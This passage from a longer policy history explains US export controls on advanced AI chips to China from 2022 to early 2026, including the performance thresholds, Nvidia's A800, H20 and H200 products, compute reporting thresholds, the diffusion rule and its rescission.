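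He called this perhaps "a failure of imagination on my part" and explained that the first Trump administration's policy had been consistent with Biden's. That was true of Huawei and ASML, but in the ZTE case the first Trump administration had already traded controls away. The omission mattered because the plan for a long technology race depended on presidents of both parties keeping the controls, and a future president could change them without Congress.

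### The letters, the speech and the rule

By summer 2022 Nvidia was about to begin full production of the H100, its most powerful chip, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. Talks with Japan and the Netherlands about chipmaking equipment were going slowly.

House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan on 2 August. Over the following week, China sent almost 200 aircraft into the island's air defence zone and fired missiles into the surrounding waters. One former official told The Wire China that these events created an "enabling environment" for the controls but did not cause them. Another told the Carnegie Endowment that it "enabled us to pull the trigger". Cabinet secretaries had approved the strategy a year earlier, so the visit can explain only the timing of the controls.

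On 26 August the Commerce Department privately sent Nvidia an "is-informed" letter, telling the company that it now needed a licence to sell the A100 and H100 to China and Russia. Nvidia's American rival AMD received a letter as well. When the news came out on 1 September, many observers assumed that the restrictions applied only to the two companies and their current chips.

Sullivan gave the first public explanation on 16 September, at a conference of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank Eric Schmidt founded after chairing the AI commission. In the speech (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*), he described the old policy as a "sliding scale" on which the United States tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He said this was no longer enough for technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, where "we must maintain as large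 of a lead as possible."

Under a sliding scale, officials relax the limit as American chips improve, so Chinese buyers can always get chips two generations old. This may have been good enough for a weapon that needs one good chip. It works less well for AI, because developers train models on thousands of chips at once. If each generation is twice as fast as the last, a company two generations behind can make up the difference by buying four times as many chips, provided it can pay for them and the electricity. Carnegie reports that officials had this workaround in mind. If the limit stays fixed, the gap widens each time Nvidia improves its products.

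The new goal, a lead as large as possible, went further than the AI commission's goal of at least two generations. Officials can work out roughly where to set the limit for a two-generation lead, but under the new goal they always have a reason to lower it.

Sullivan also said in the speech that export controls had forced Russia to put dishwasher chips in military equipment, and had shown that such controls could "impose costs on adversaries" as well as prevent harm. According to The Wire China, the plan for China predated the Russia controls, although the speech made them sound like the model for it.

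BIS published the rule on 7 October. It had four connected parts, as CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* (2022) explained that month:

- Any company needed a licence to sell chips above a certain performance limit to anyone in China, including an American firm with a data centre there, and BIS would presume denial.
- Foundries outside China could not make such chips for Chinese designers if they used American machines or software.
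- Chinese factories could not buy American machines for making advanced chips, and Americans could not help them make those chips.
- Chinese companies could not buy American components for building chipmaking machines of their own.

The third part applied to logic chips at roughly 16 nanometres and below. SMIC had just begun mass-producing 14-nanometre chips, so the rule targeted a capability China already had. CSIS concluded that Washington had moved from merely trying to stay ahead of China's chip industry to trying to set it back.

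The August letters had restricted the chips before the chipmaking machines, the reverse of the order the CSET researchers had advised, presumably in part because chips were easier to restrict. American companies designed the best AI chips, so Washington could stop those sales alone, but it needed other governments' help to stop sales of the machines.

### What the officials were worried about

The rule's official purpose was to slow China's military modernisation and limit human rights abuses that relied on surveillance technology. Former officials gave WIRED a wider range of motives. Some were thinking explicitly of AGI. Others feared uses of AI such as automated hacking, propaganda or the design of biological weapons. Still others said their worries were not directly about AI, and mentioned reports that a Chinese company may have used American software to design chips for a supercomputer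 that helped develop hypersonic missiles.

The rule's design gives some evidence about which of these mattered most. The performance limit covered only chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data with other chips very quickly. Developers need that combination to train and run large AI models in data centres. China could still buy powerful chips meant for single computers, such as game consoles. Police facial recognition can often run on much less than a cluster of H100 chips, so surveillance explains the limit poorly. Missile research explains it better, since the rule also covered supercomputers, but officials had been restricting Chinese military supercomputing centres by name since 2015.

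CSIS argued that naming military buyers was not enough. The National University of Defense Technology had kept building supercomputers with banned Intel processors, which it got through shell companies, and China's policy of "military-civil fusion" was meant to give the armed forces access to the best commercial AI. If officials could not tell military buyers from civilian ones, they could keep chips from the military only by cutting off every buyer in China. This is the best argument for the official justification, and it explains why the ban also covered hospitals and climate scientists.

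Large-scale AI fits the rule best, but the rule is consistent with officials having either AGI or more specific dangers in mind, because the same chips would serve for both. The written record from the time is also limited. In the September speech, Sullivan listed AI beside microelectronics and quantum computing and mentioned military modernisation, but he did not mention AGI. The Situation Room exercise is better evidence that the White House took AGI seriously that year, though this evidence also rests mainly on Sullivan's word.

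The Pentagon supported the controls partly because it worried about Chinese military progress. But the Carnegie history concludes that officials also wanted to preserve a large American lead in general-purpose technology, especially advanced computing. That aim was broader than the one they announced. Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's 2025 AI plan, overstated the case when he told The Wire China that the military justification was "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves" and that the controls were really about economic competition.

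### Japan and the Netherlands

The United States still needed Dutch and Japanese help with the controls on machines. American officials had been negotiating with the two governments for months before October, but both were reluctant to give up exports and risk Chinese retaliation.

The White House went ahead without its allies. Estevez called this "a down payment" that would show them the United States was willing to hurt its own companies first. He told WIRED that the pitch to both governments was that "artificial intelligence is the future", and that they accepted it. Kazuto Suzuki of the University of Tokyo agreed that Japan mainly wanted to keep China from developing military AI, but told The Wire China that Tokyo was also plainly following Washington. Suzuki said the Japanese government could accept the lost sales but not a conflict with the United States.

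The talks sped up after the rule came out. In January 2023 Biden met the prime ministers of Japan and the Netherlands, and Sullivan hosted their national security officials at Blair House, the government's guest house. He gave them three arrows stitched together on white fabric, a reference to a Japanese parable about strength in numbers. By the end of the month both governments had agreed to adopt similar controls on chipmaking equipment.

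The United States, the Netherlands and Japan continued to disagree about which machines and Chinese companies to restrict, and whether engineers could service machines already in China. The American rules were stricter on each point. Raimondo became more involved in the talks after the Dutch and Japanese trade ministers took over for their governments, and a person familiar with the talks recalled that she was willing to threaten the allies.

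Washington could instead have applied the foreign direct product rule to foreign chipmaking machines from the start and told the allies that their companies could no longer sell them to China. Schneider suggested to Sullivan that not doing so was the policy's biggest missed opportunity, since exports of equipment to China had doubled and then doubled again. Sullivan accepted that China got more machines as a result. He thought coercing allies would have hurt the United States more in the long run, but admitted he could not prove it.

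### Objections and answers

A *New York Times* writer called the October rule a "declaration of economic war", and other critics found it too sweeping because the chips had so many civilian uses. Sullivan answered with the phrase "small yard, high fence", meaning that the government would put strict controls on a few technologies with serious military uses and leave the rest of the trade alone. He told *The Wire China* that China could still buy many kinds of chips for games and electronics.

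"Small yard, high fence" sounds more modest than "as large of a lead as possible", but the first concerns how many technologies to restrict and the second how strictly to restrict them. The two are compatible in principle but conflicted in practice. A former senior official told the Carnegie Endowment that "small yard, high fence" meant "too many things to too many people, even within the administration". CNAS (2024) argued that the strategy's goal of fundamentally changing the balance of technological power conflicted with its goal of not upending trade. ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025) supported a small yard but objected that the administration kept enlarging it.

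A second objection was that the ban would help Chinese chip designers. Nvidia had about 95 per cent of AI chip sales in China, by one estimate that CSIS cites, partly because programmers relied on its CUDA software. Without customers, Chinese designers could not pay to develop the better chips they needed to attract them. The ban would give them those customers. CSIS thought this criticism would be reasonable if the August letters were the whole policy, but that the other parts of the October rule addressed it. Chinese designers might now have buyers, but the rule stopped foreign foundries from making their best chips and kept Chinese foundries from getting the machines to do so.

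The answer therefore depended on the equipment controls, which needed foreign help and took longest to put in place. Before October, China had been buying far more equipment than it immediately needed because it expected a ban, and the gaps between American, Dutch and Japanese rules gave it more time to buy.

Officials also replied to the Treasury's argument for keeping China dependent by saying that the dependence would not last anyway, because Xi had been trying to replace American chips and software for years. That is right about the Chinese government but less convincing about Chinese companies, which had kept buying Nvidia's chips because they were better and now had a reason to help a domestic supplier improve.

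Sullivan has also played down the cost to American companies. He told The Verge that when Nvidia objected in 2022 that it would lose a lot of money, it was worth less than $400 billion. Three years later it was worth several trillion. The controls did not ruin Nvidia, although it might have earned more without them. Its Chinese revenue almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, while China's share of its total revenue fell from 21 to 13 per cent.

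Before the rule came out, officials worried most about retaliation, including whether Beijing might target Apple or cut off critical minerals. Sullivan says they kept the controls narrow partly to signal that the United States could do more and was choosing not to. China responded by restricting gallium and germanium, which he called "quite manageable". He contrasts this with 2025, when Trump imposed tariffs of 145 per cent and China cut off rare earths. Restraint may have limited China's initial response, but by 2025 China had also had three more years to prepare. Sullivan concedes that his administration knew about the dependence on Chinese rare earths and did not move fast enough to reduce it.

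## Chip limits and compute thresholds in federal policy, 2022–2025

In August 2022, BIS sent letters that named two Nvidia chips. A rule for the whole industry had to be more general, because Nvidia could otherwise have sold the same designs under new names. BIS therefore defined the restricted chips by numerical specifications that exporters could check on a data sheet. Within about a year, four departments were arguing over those specifications, and President Joe Biden had put a similar numerical threshold for AI models into an executive order.

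### The A100 and the A800

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence for China if a chip met two conditions at once:

- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions and every connection except those to memory.
- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, came to 4,800 or more.

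The multiplication is needed because a chip works faster on shorter numbers. Nvidia's data sheet rates the A100 at 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 312 trillion on 16-bit numbers, and both give the same result:

624 × 8 = 312 × 16 = 4,992

Nvidia also advertises double these speeds for data in which half the numbers are zeros, because the chip can skip the zeros, but BIS told exporters to ignore the doubled figures. The A100's NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips, runs at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the limit on transfer rate. The A100 also exceeded the speed limit by only 4 per cent, so officials had evidently set both limits with this chip in mind.

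A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia had to change only one feature. By November 2022 it was offering Chinese customers the A800. According to Lenovo Press, which publishes product guides for Lenovo's servers, the only difference from the A100 was that NVLink ran at 400 gigabytes per second. The A800 still scored 4,992 for speed, but it did not need a licence. BIS had also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the higher transfer rate, so Nvidia could not just slow the A100's links with software that a customer might undo. An Nvidia spokesperson said the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*.

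The rule also set no speed limit for chips with slow links, so Chinese companies could legally buy the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia released for China in 2023. Lenovo Press lists one H800 model at 3,026 trillion 8-bit operations per second when it skips zeros, or 1,513 trillion by the method BIS used. That gives it a score of 12,104, about two and a half times the limit, and makes it more than twice as fast as the A100, which Chinese companies could not legally buy.

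Officials had included the transfer rate because slow links leave chips waiting for one another when thousands of them train a model together. But engineers can arrange the work so that chips exchange less data or keep calculating during transfers. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly did this with a few thousand H800s (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, 2026). A year after the first rule, BIS acknowledged that some chips below its limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

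### The dispute over a replacement

Four former officials told The Wire China that the departments spent months in 2023 debating where to set the new limit. One person said the Commerce Department, under Gina Raimondo, proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800. The other three departments and the White House rejected the proposal. Raimondo favoured other parts of the revision, including its extension to more countries.

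The account of Commerce's proposal comes from a single unnamed source, and Raimondo did not respond to the magazine, but it fits her doubts about trying to hold China back. In public, she took a harder line. In December 2023, after the new rule came out, CSIS reported that she warned chip companies that if they designed products around a "cut line" that still let China do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

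The A800 exceeded the new limits. A dispute among departments over a chip's specifications had ended with the White House taking a side. That would have been hard to imagine in 2014, when civil servants refused Intel's licence.

### Total processing performance and performance density

BIS released the revision on 17 October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the transfer rate and defined a chip's speed more carefully:

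total processing performance = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second × bit length

A multiply-accumulate step is one multiplication followed by one addition, which is the basic step in multiplying matrices. Chip companies count it as two operations, hence the 2. For a chip with several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores, and if the chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. The A100 still comes to 4,992. Companies had complained that the 2022 rule did not define an "operation", and BIS worked out the new formula with a technical advisory committee that includes industry engineers. (The revision was not free of confusion either. In a reply to one comment BIS said it was keeping the transfer rate, but the new control has no such test.)

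BIS also added a second measure:

performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres

Only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors counts toward the area. The density limit keeps companies from avoiding the ban by dividing a chip into smaller ones. If Nvidia cut the A100 design into three equal chips, each would score 1,664, far below the 4,800 threshold, but the three together would do the work of one A100. The density limit would still block their sale, because dividing the chip reduces speed and area by the same proportion and leaves density unchanged.

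For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the two measures produced these rules for sales to China:

| Total processing performance | Performance density | What the seller needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | A licence, which BIS would presume to deny |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | A licence, which BIS would presume to deny |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | To notify BIS and wait up to 25 days for an objection |
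| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | To notify BIS and wait up to 25 days for an objection |
| Anything else | | No licence under this control |

Chips for other uses, such as gaming, were exempt below 4,800, and at or above it their sellers could use the notification procedure.

Applying the formulas to Nvidia's specifications gives the following results. The H20 is the chip that Nvidia designed for China after the revision.

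| Chip | 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Total processing performance | Area (mm²) | Performance density | NVLink (GB/s) | Licence for China, 2022 rule | Licence for China, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 624 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |

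The H20's speed score of 2,368 was under the limit of 2,400, and its density of 2.9 was under the 3.2 that would have applied at that speed. The speed limit was the binding constraint. Nvidia used the same large piece of silicon as in the H100 but disabled most of its arithmetic capacity, and the large area kept the density low. Because BIS no longer tested the transfer rate, Nvidia could give the H20 the H100's full 900 gigabytes per second.

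Nvidia designed two smaller chips for China in the same way, and each of the three fell just below a different threshold in the rule. The L20 scored about 1,910, with a density of 3.1 against the limit of 3.2. The L2 scored 1,544, just below the 1,600 at which the control began.

The revision also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated, because BIS had found Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. BIS would presume approval for most of the added countries.

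BIS also asked companies whether they could build chips that would work only in small groups. In its example, up to 256 AI chips could exchange data quickly but send no more than one gigabyte per second outside the group. Each chip would use a cryptographic key to check that neighbouring chips belonged to the group. A customer could run small or medium AI projects on such chips but could not join thousands of them to train a large model. This would have restricted the training of large models, which was BIS's concern, directly rather than through a proxy measure, but no company had such a product ready to sell.

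### Memory

BIS extended the limits to high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, requiring a licence for stacks with a memory bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. This density is the rate at which a stack can move data divided by the area of its package. A stack of 100 square millimetres could therefore move at most 200 gigabytes per second without a licence, while each of the five stacks in an H100 moves about 670. BIS used the foreign direct product rule to apply the limit to Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea.

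The memory limit did not apply to memory already packaged with a processor. Nvidia could still sell the H20 with its 96 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, but Samsung could not sell memory stacks separately to Chinese companies for use with their own processors. The main target was Huawei, whose best AI chips still used Samsung's HBM2E, a generation that CSIS said Chinese manufacturers had not yet mastered. The limit may delay Huawei only briefly, since Chinese memory companies had announced plans to ship the next generation, HBM3, by 2026.

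### The 10²⁶ threshold

On 30 October 2023, thirteen days after the revised chip rule came out, Biden signed an executive order on AI that applied a compute threshold to American developers. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to report their training plans, protections against model theft and safety test results to the Commerce Department. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. Companies also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. Biden imposed these requirements under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence.

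The number of chips needed to reach the threshold depends on utilisation, the share of its peak speed that a chip averages. At 40 per cent, a reasonable figure for a large training run on 16-bit numbers, one H100 does this many operations in a day:

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations

Reaching 10²⁶ therefore takes about 2.9 million chip-days:

| H100s | Days to reach 10²⁶ operations |
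|---|---|
| 10,000 | 290 |
| 32,000 | 90 |
| 100,000 | 29 |

To train a model of that size in 90 days, a developer would need 43,000 H100s at 30 per cent utilisation, or about 217,000 H20s at 40 per cent. Under the chip limits, a Chinese company could still train such a model, but it would need about five times as many chips.

BIS's chip rule multiplied operations by their bit length, but the executive order counted an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. An H100 does twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so a developer that switched to 8-bit training could cross the order's threshold in half the time without training a better model.

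No publicly known model had reached 10²⁶ operations when Biden signed the order. The European Union's AI Act used a lower threshold of 10²⁵, which already covered GPT-4 and similar models, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo 2025). Biden's threshold was a way to get early notice of the next generation of models, and the order let the commerce secretary replace it with a better definition. In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but had not finished it when Biden left office. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

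### The national security memorandum

The AI order also directed the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, to oversee a memorandum on AI and national security. Biden signed it on 24 October 2024, and Sullivan presented it in a speech at the National Defense University. In it, Biden told the intelligence agencies to make tracking foreign spying on American AI companies and their chip suppliers a priority. He also made the AI Safety Institute, a small office in the Commerce Department, the government's main contact for companies that volunteered their models for safety testing. The National Security Agency and the Energy Department would handle classified tests for cyber and nuclear risks.

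The memorandum defined frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, by performance rather than by a compute threshold. A model counted if it scored near the best available on widely accepted benchmarks. Officials can use this definition to choose models for voluntary testing, but it would work poorly as a trigger for advance notice, because nobody can measure a model's performance before training it, whereas a developer has to plan its computing in advance.

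### The diffusion rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced its most ambitious use of these numbers. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion set out how many advanced AI chips almost every country in the world could buy. It sorted countries into three tiers:

- The first tier consisted of the United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, whose companies could buy as many chips as they liked.
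- The second contained most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, and had limited allowances.
- The third included China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes, which in effect could not buy the chips.

BIS expressed the allowances in total processing performance. Each second-tier country had 790 million units through 2027. Dividing by the H100's 15,832 gives:

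790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

Caputo describes the allowance as 50,000 chips a year, but it was a single total for the three years. At 40 per cent utilisation, 50,000 H100s would take about 58 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. A country that put its whole allowance in one place could have trained a model at the threshold, but it could not have kept pace as American clusters grew.

Countries and companies could get more chips in several ways. A buyer could order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without using any of its country's allowance. A government that signed an agreement with the United States on security and export controls could double its country's allowance. A company in a second-tier country that met strict security standards could install computing power there equal to up to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. Large American cloud companies could get a general authorisation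 if they kept at least half of their AI computing power in the United States, no more than a quarter outside the first tier, and no more than 7 per cent in any one second-tier country.

The rule also imposed the first American export control on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without training it, so limiting China's access to chips would achieve less if China could steal or buy the weights. The control applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It exempted models whose weights the developer had published, and any closed model less powerful than the best published one. As published models improved, the control would cover fewer closed models without officials having to rewrite it.

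#### The argument over the rule

By late 2024 officials worried that China was getting chips through third countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Michael Horowitz, a Defense Department official who worked on the rule, told The Wire China that both parties then saw diversion to China as the biggest risk. With allowances, officials could limit the damage if one country's controls failed and offer more chips to governments and companies that improved their security. But Horowitz also said that the more Washington restricted sales, the more it might create "potential market vacuums" for Chinese companies to fill.

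Ned Finkle, Nvidia's head of government affairs, publicly called the rule a "200+ page regulatory morass, drafted in secret and without proper legislative review". The complaint about the process had some merit, though Nvidia also had an interest in selling as many chips as possible. The rule limited how much computing power more than 100 countries could buy, and officials issued it days before they left office. Companies did not have to comply until 15 May, so Trump's appointees would decide whether it took effect.

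The evidence from 2025 favours the rule's supporters on whether China could fill a market vacuum. Huawei's output of AI chips that year was about 5 per cent of Nvidia's, according to estimates that Del Sozzo and colleagues cite. Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Congress in June that China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far fewer than it needed at home. A Chinese company that could not meet domestic demand was unlikely to sell many chips to Poland or India. But the allowances ran through 2027, and a government that felt insulted by its tier had a reason to look for other suppliers over the longer term.

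David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, called for the rule's removal in May 2025. He agreed that Washington should stop chips from reaching China but objected to limiting "legitimate sales to the rest of the world". On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. That ended the country allowances and the control on model weights. The chip limits of October 2023 stayed in force, and the Trump administration later made separate decisions about the H20 and the faster H200.

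### Can a number keep up?

Critics object that the technology changes faster than officials can revise the numbers, and that companies design products to stay within the limits. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) called the approach "deeply flawed" because better software lets developers do more with permitted chips. They cited the Chinese company Tencent, which trained a leading open model on H20 chips.

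Nvidia did design chips to pass the export limits, but any limit leaves some product just below it, so the limits are better judged by how much performance Nvidia had to give up. The A800 kept all of the A100's arithmetic speed and lost a third of its link speed, while the H20 lost 85 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed. A Chinese buyer could make up for that loss by buying more chips, but this was expensive. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that the B300, Nvidia's best chip of 2025, delivered about five times as much total processing performance per dollar as the H20. Tencent trained a good model on H20s, but it could have trained a larger one for the same money on H100s.

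The 2023 limits closed the gap in officials' first test, but they did less to restrict running models, which often depends more on memory than on arithmetic. BIS had no limit on memory inside a finished chip, and the H20 had more memory than the standard H100.

The effects of the chip limits and the compute threshold also change in opposite ways over time. A fixed chip limit leaves Chinese buyers further behind each year. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, or about elevenfold in five years. By 2025 the best chip available in the United States had 23.6 times the total processing performance of the best one Nvidia could sell to China without a licence. But a fixed limit also gradually covers more ordinary products, as the limits on computer exports did in the 1990s.

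A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year as developers spend more on training, and it can still miss the ones that matter. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each of 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a thirtieth of Biden's threshold, although V3 came close to the best American models of the time on many tests. Caputo argues more broadly that developers increasingly improve models by having them reason for longer when they answer a question, and that a threshold based on initial training doesn't count that computing. He also wrote in early 2025 that training ever larger models might be reaching its limits. The largest known training run is now five times the 10²⁶ threshold, so the threshold would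 now cover models as Biden's officials intended, but it would still leave out computing done after the initial training. One remedy is to count later training too, as California did in its 2025 AI safety law, which also uses 10²⁶.

Defenders reply that officials can update a number, and the law makes this easy because Congress exempted export controls from the usual requirement to propose a rule and wait for comments. BIS also resisted long notice periods, because Chinese buyers would use the time to stock up. But the first revision took a year, during which Nvidia sold A800s and H800s. BIS then left the H20 unrestricted for the rest of Biden's term, although Raimondo had promised to control any such chip the day after it appeared. Former officials told The Wire China that they would eventually have restricted it. Thea Kendler, who ran BIS's licensing side under Biden, said that officials'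 information kept changing, which created "the need to constantly update". The 2023 dispute suggests that disagreement between departments also caused delay, since they needed months to agree on which score was too high, though they could calculate a chip's score in minutes.

The best argument for a numerical threshold is that the alternatives have been harder to enforce, as the Chinese military's purchases through shell companies showed. An exporter can dispute what a customer intends, but not the chip speed on its own data sheet. BIS used a numerical threshold again after the reports about TSMC and Huawei. In January 2025, it told foundries to presume that any advanced processor needed a licence unless BIS had approved the customer. The presumption did not apply if an approved packaging company confirmed that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in an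 H100. The packaging company can check the transistor count even if TSMC cannot find out who is behind an order.

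## The H20 and H200 sales to China, 2025–2026

When Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, Nvidia could sell the H20 in China without a licence. By the end of that year his administration had stopped those sales, allowed them again in exchange for a share of the revenue, and agreed to let China buy the H200, which does arithmetic nearly seven times as fast as the H20. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump shortly before each decision to allow sales.

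### DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration, DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. R1 performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best comparable model, and anyone could download it. A week later Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent in a day, and the company lost about $590 billion in value, then a record. Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry. Huang met Trump at the White House on 31 January.

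Investors were reacting to a very low figure for the cost of V3, the model on which DeepSeek had built R1. DeepSeek reported that the training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which it priced at $2 an hour:

2.788 million × $2 ≈ $5.6 million

This leaves out staff, earlier experiments and the cost of buying the chips, so it is not what DeepSeek spent to develop the model.

Opponents of the export controls thought DeepSeek had shown that the controls did not work, or that they had pushed Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Supporters pointed out that Nvidia had sold the H800 legally through the gap in the 2022 rule, so V3 was better evidence that the limit was badly drawn than that it was useless. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Howard Lutnick, then Trump's nominee for commerce secretary,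 sided with the supporters at his Senate hearing that month and promised to be tough on chip sales.

R1 also made the H20 look more dangerous. A reasoning model does much more computing each time it answers a question, and the H20 was still good at that work because its memory was faster than the standard H100's. Chinese companies ordered large numbers of H20s after R1 came out.

### The April restriction

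In early April Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, where a seat reportedly cost $1 million. NPR reported on 9 April that the White House had dropped a plan to restrict the H20 after the dinner. The same day, the government privately told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the chip to China.

According to the company's filing to investors (NVIDIA, 2025), the requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its bandwidth for exchanging data with other chips, or a combination of the two. Officials said they were worried the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. On 14 April they added that the requirement would last for the "indefinite future".

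BIS had dropped the limit on data exchange from its published rule in 2023, and officials now brought it back for one product. Their reason resembled the one they had given for stopping Intel's sales a decade earlier. But because they acted by letter, they never had to publish or defend a limit, and could undo the restriction just by granting licences.

Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the restriction also covered AMD's MI308. Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments because it had designed the H20 for China and had few other customers for it. In May, Huang publicly called the export controls a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years.

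### The July reversal

Huang met Trump at the White House on 10 July. Four days later Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences for the H20.

Officials gave several reasons for allowing the sales. Lutnick told CNBC that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that the United States should sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. He also connected the decision to the agreement under which China resumed exports of rare earth magnets. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the restriction a "negotiating chip" that the administration had used in trade talks in Geneva and London. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, argued that the sales would keep Huawei from taking the whole Chinese market.

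Bessent's explanation is the hardest to reconcile with the one given in April. If the H20 might help a Chinese military supercomputer, a shipment of magnets does not reduce that risk. The restriction came a month before the Geneva talks, so officials may have imposed it for security reasons and only later found that they could trade it. Twenty former officials and policy experts, including Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, wrote to Lutnick on 28 July asking him to restore the restriction.

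### Fifteen per cent

BIS had still not issued any licences when Huang met Trump again on 6 August, but it began issuing them two days later. On 10 August the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from H20 and MI308 sales in China.

Trump confirmed this at a press conference on 11 August. He said he had asked Huang for 20 per cent and Huang had talked him down to 15. He called the H20 "obsolete" and said China already had an equivalent. He also said he might allow a version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation, with its performance cut by 30 to 50 per cent, and that Huang would return to discuss it.

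The H20 was far behind for training. By 2025 the best chip on sale in the United States had 23.6 times its total processing performance. But the H20 was still good at running models, and Chinese companies are unlikely to have wanted so many if they could get an equivalent at home. The president's remark about Blackwell mattered more, because it described a much larger concession than the one he had just made. A chip with 23.6 times the H20's score would still have nearly 12 times its score after a 50 per cent reduction, and more than 16 times after a 30 per cent reduction.

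The US government collected very little from the 15 per cent arrangement, because Chinese officials discouraged purchases. On 31 July China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had hidden tracking or shutdown functions, citing proposals in Congress to put location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that it did. Over the following weeks Chinese officials told companies to avoid the H20, and the *Financial Times* reported that Lutnick's comment about addiction had offended them. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, which would put the government's 15 per cent share at $7.5 million.

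### From Blackwell to the H200

Before meeting President Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October, Trump said they might discuss Blackwell, but afterwards he said they had not. Cabinet members could evidently still talk him out of a sale. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Lutnick and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had all advised him against selling a Blackwell chip to China.

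Huang met Trump in Washington on 3 December. On 8 December, Trump announced on social media that he had told Xi he would allow sales of the H200 to approved customers, and that the US government would receive 25 per cent. The announcement also covered AMD's MI325X, according to JD Supra. Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, stayed off limits.

The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so Trump was offering Chinese companies a better version of the chip that Biden's officials had hurried to keep from them in 2022. Both chips have a total processing performance of 15,832, and the best American chip of 2025 scored about 3.5 times as high. Matching the processing performance of one of those top chips took nearly 24 H20s, but would take only three or four H200s.

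### The licensing rule of January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) implemented the decision in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. The rule kept the licence requirement but replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X has a total processing performance of about 20,900, so BIS had plainly set the limit to include a product the president had already approved.

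An exporter also has to certify or show that:

- sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or use foundry capacity needed for chips for American users;
- the combined processing performance sent to China and Macau will be at most half of what American customers have received of the same product;
- the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and no barred party will get remote access to them;
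- the buyer screens its own customers, and has named any remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will check the specifications of every shipment, by testing samples if it prefers.

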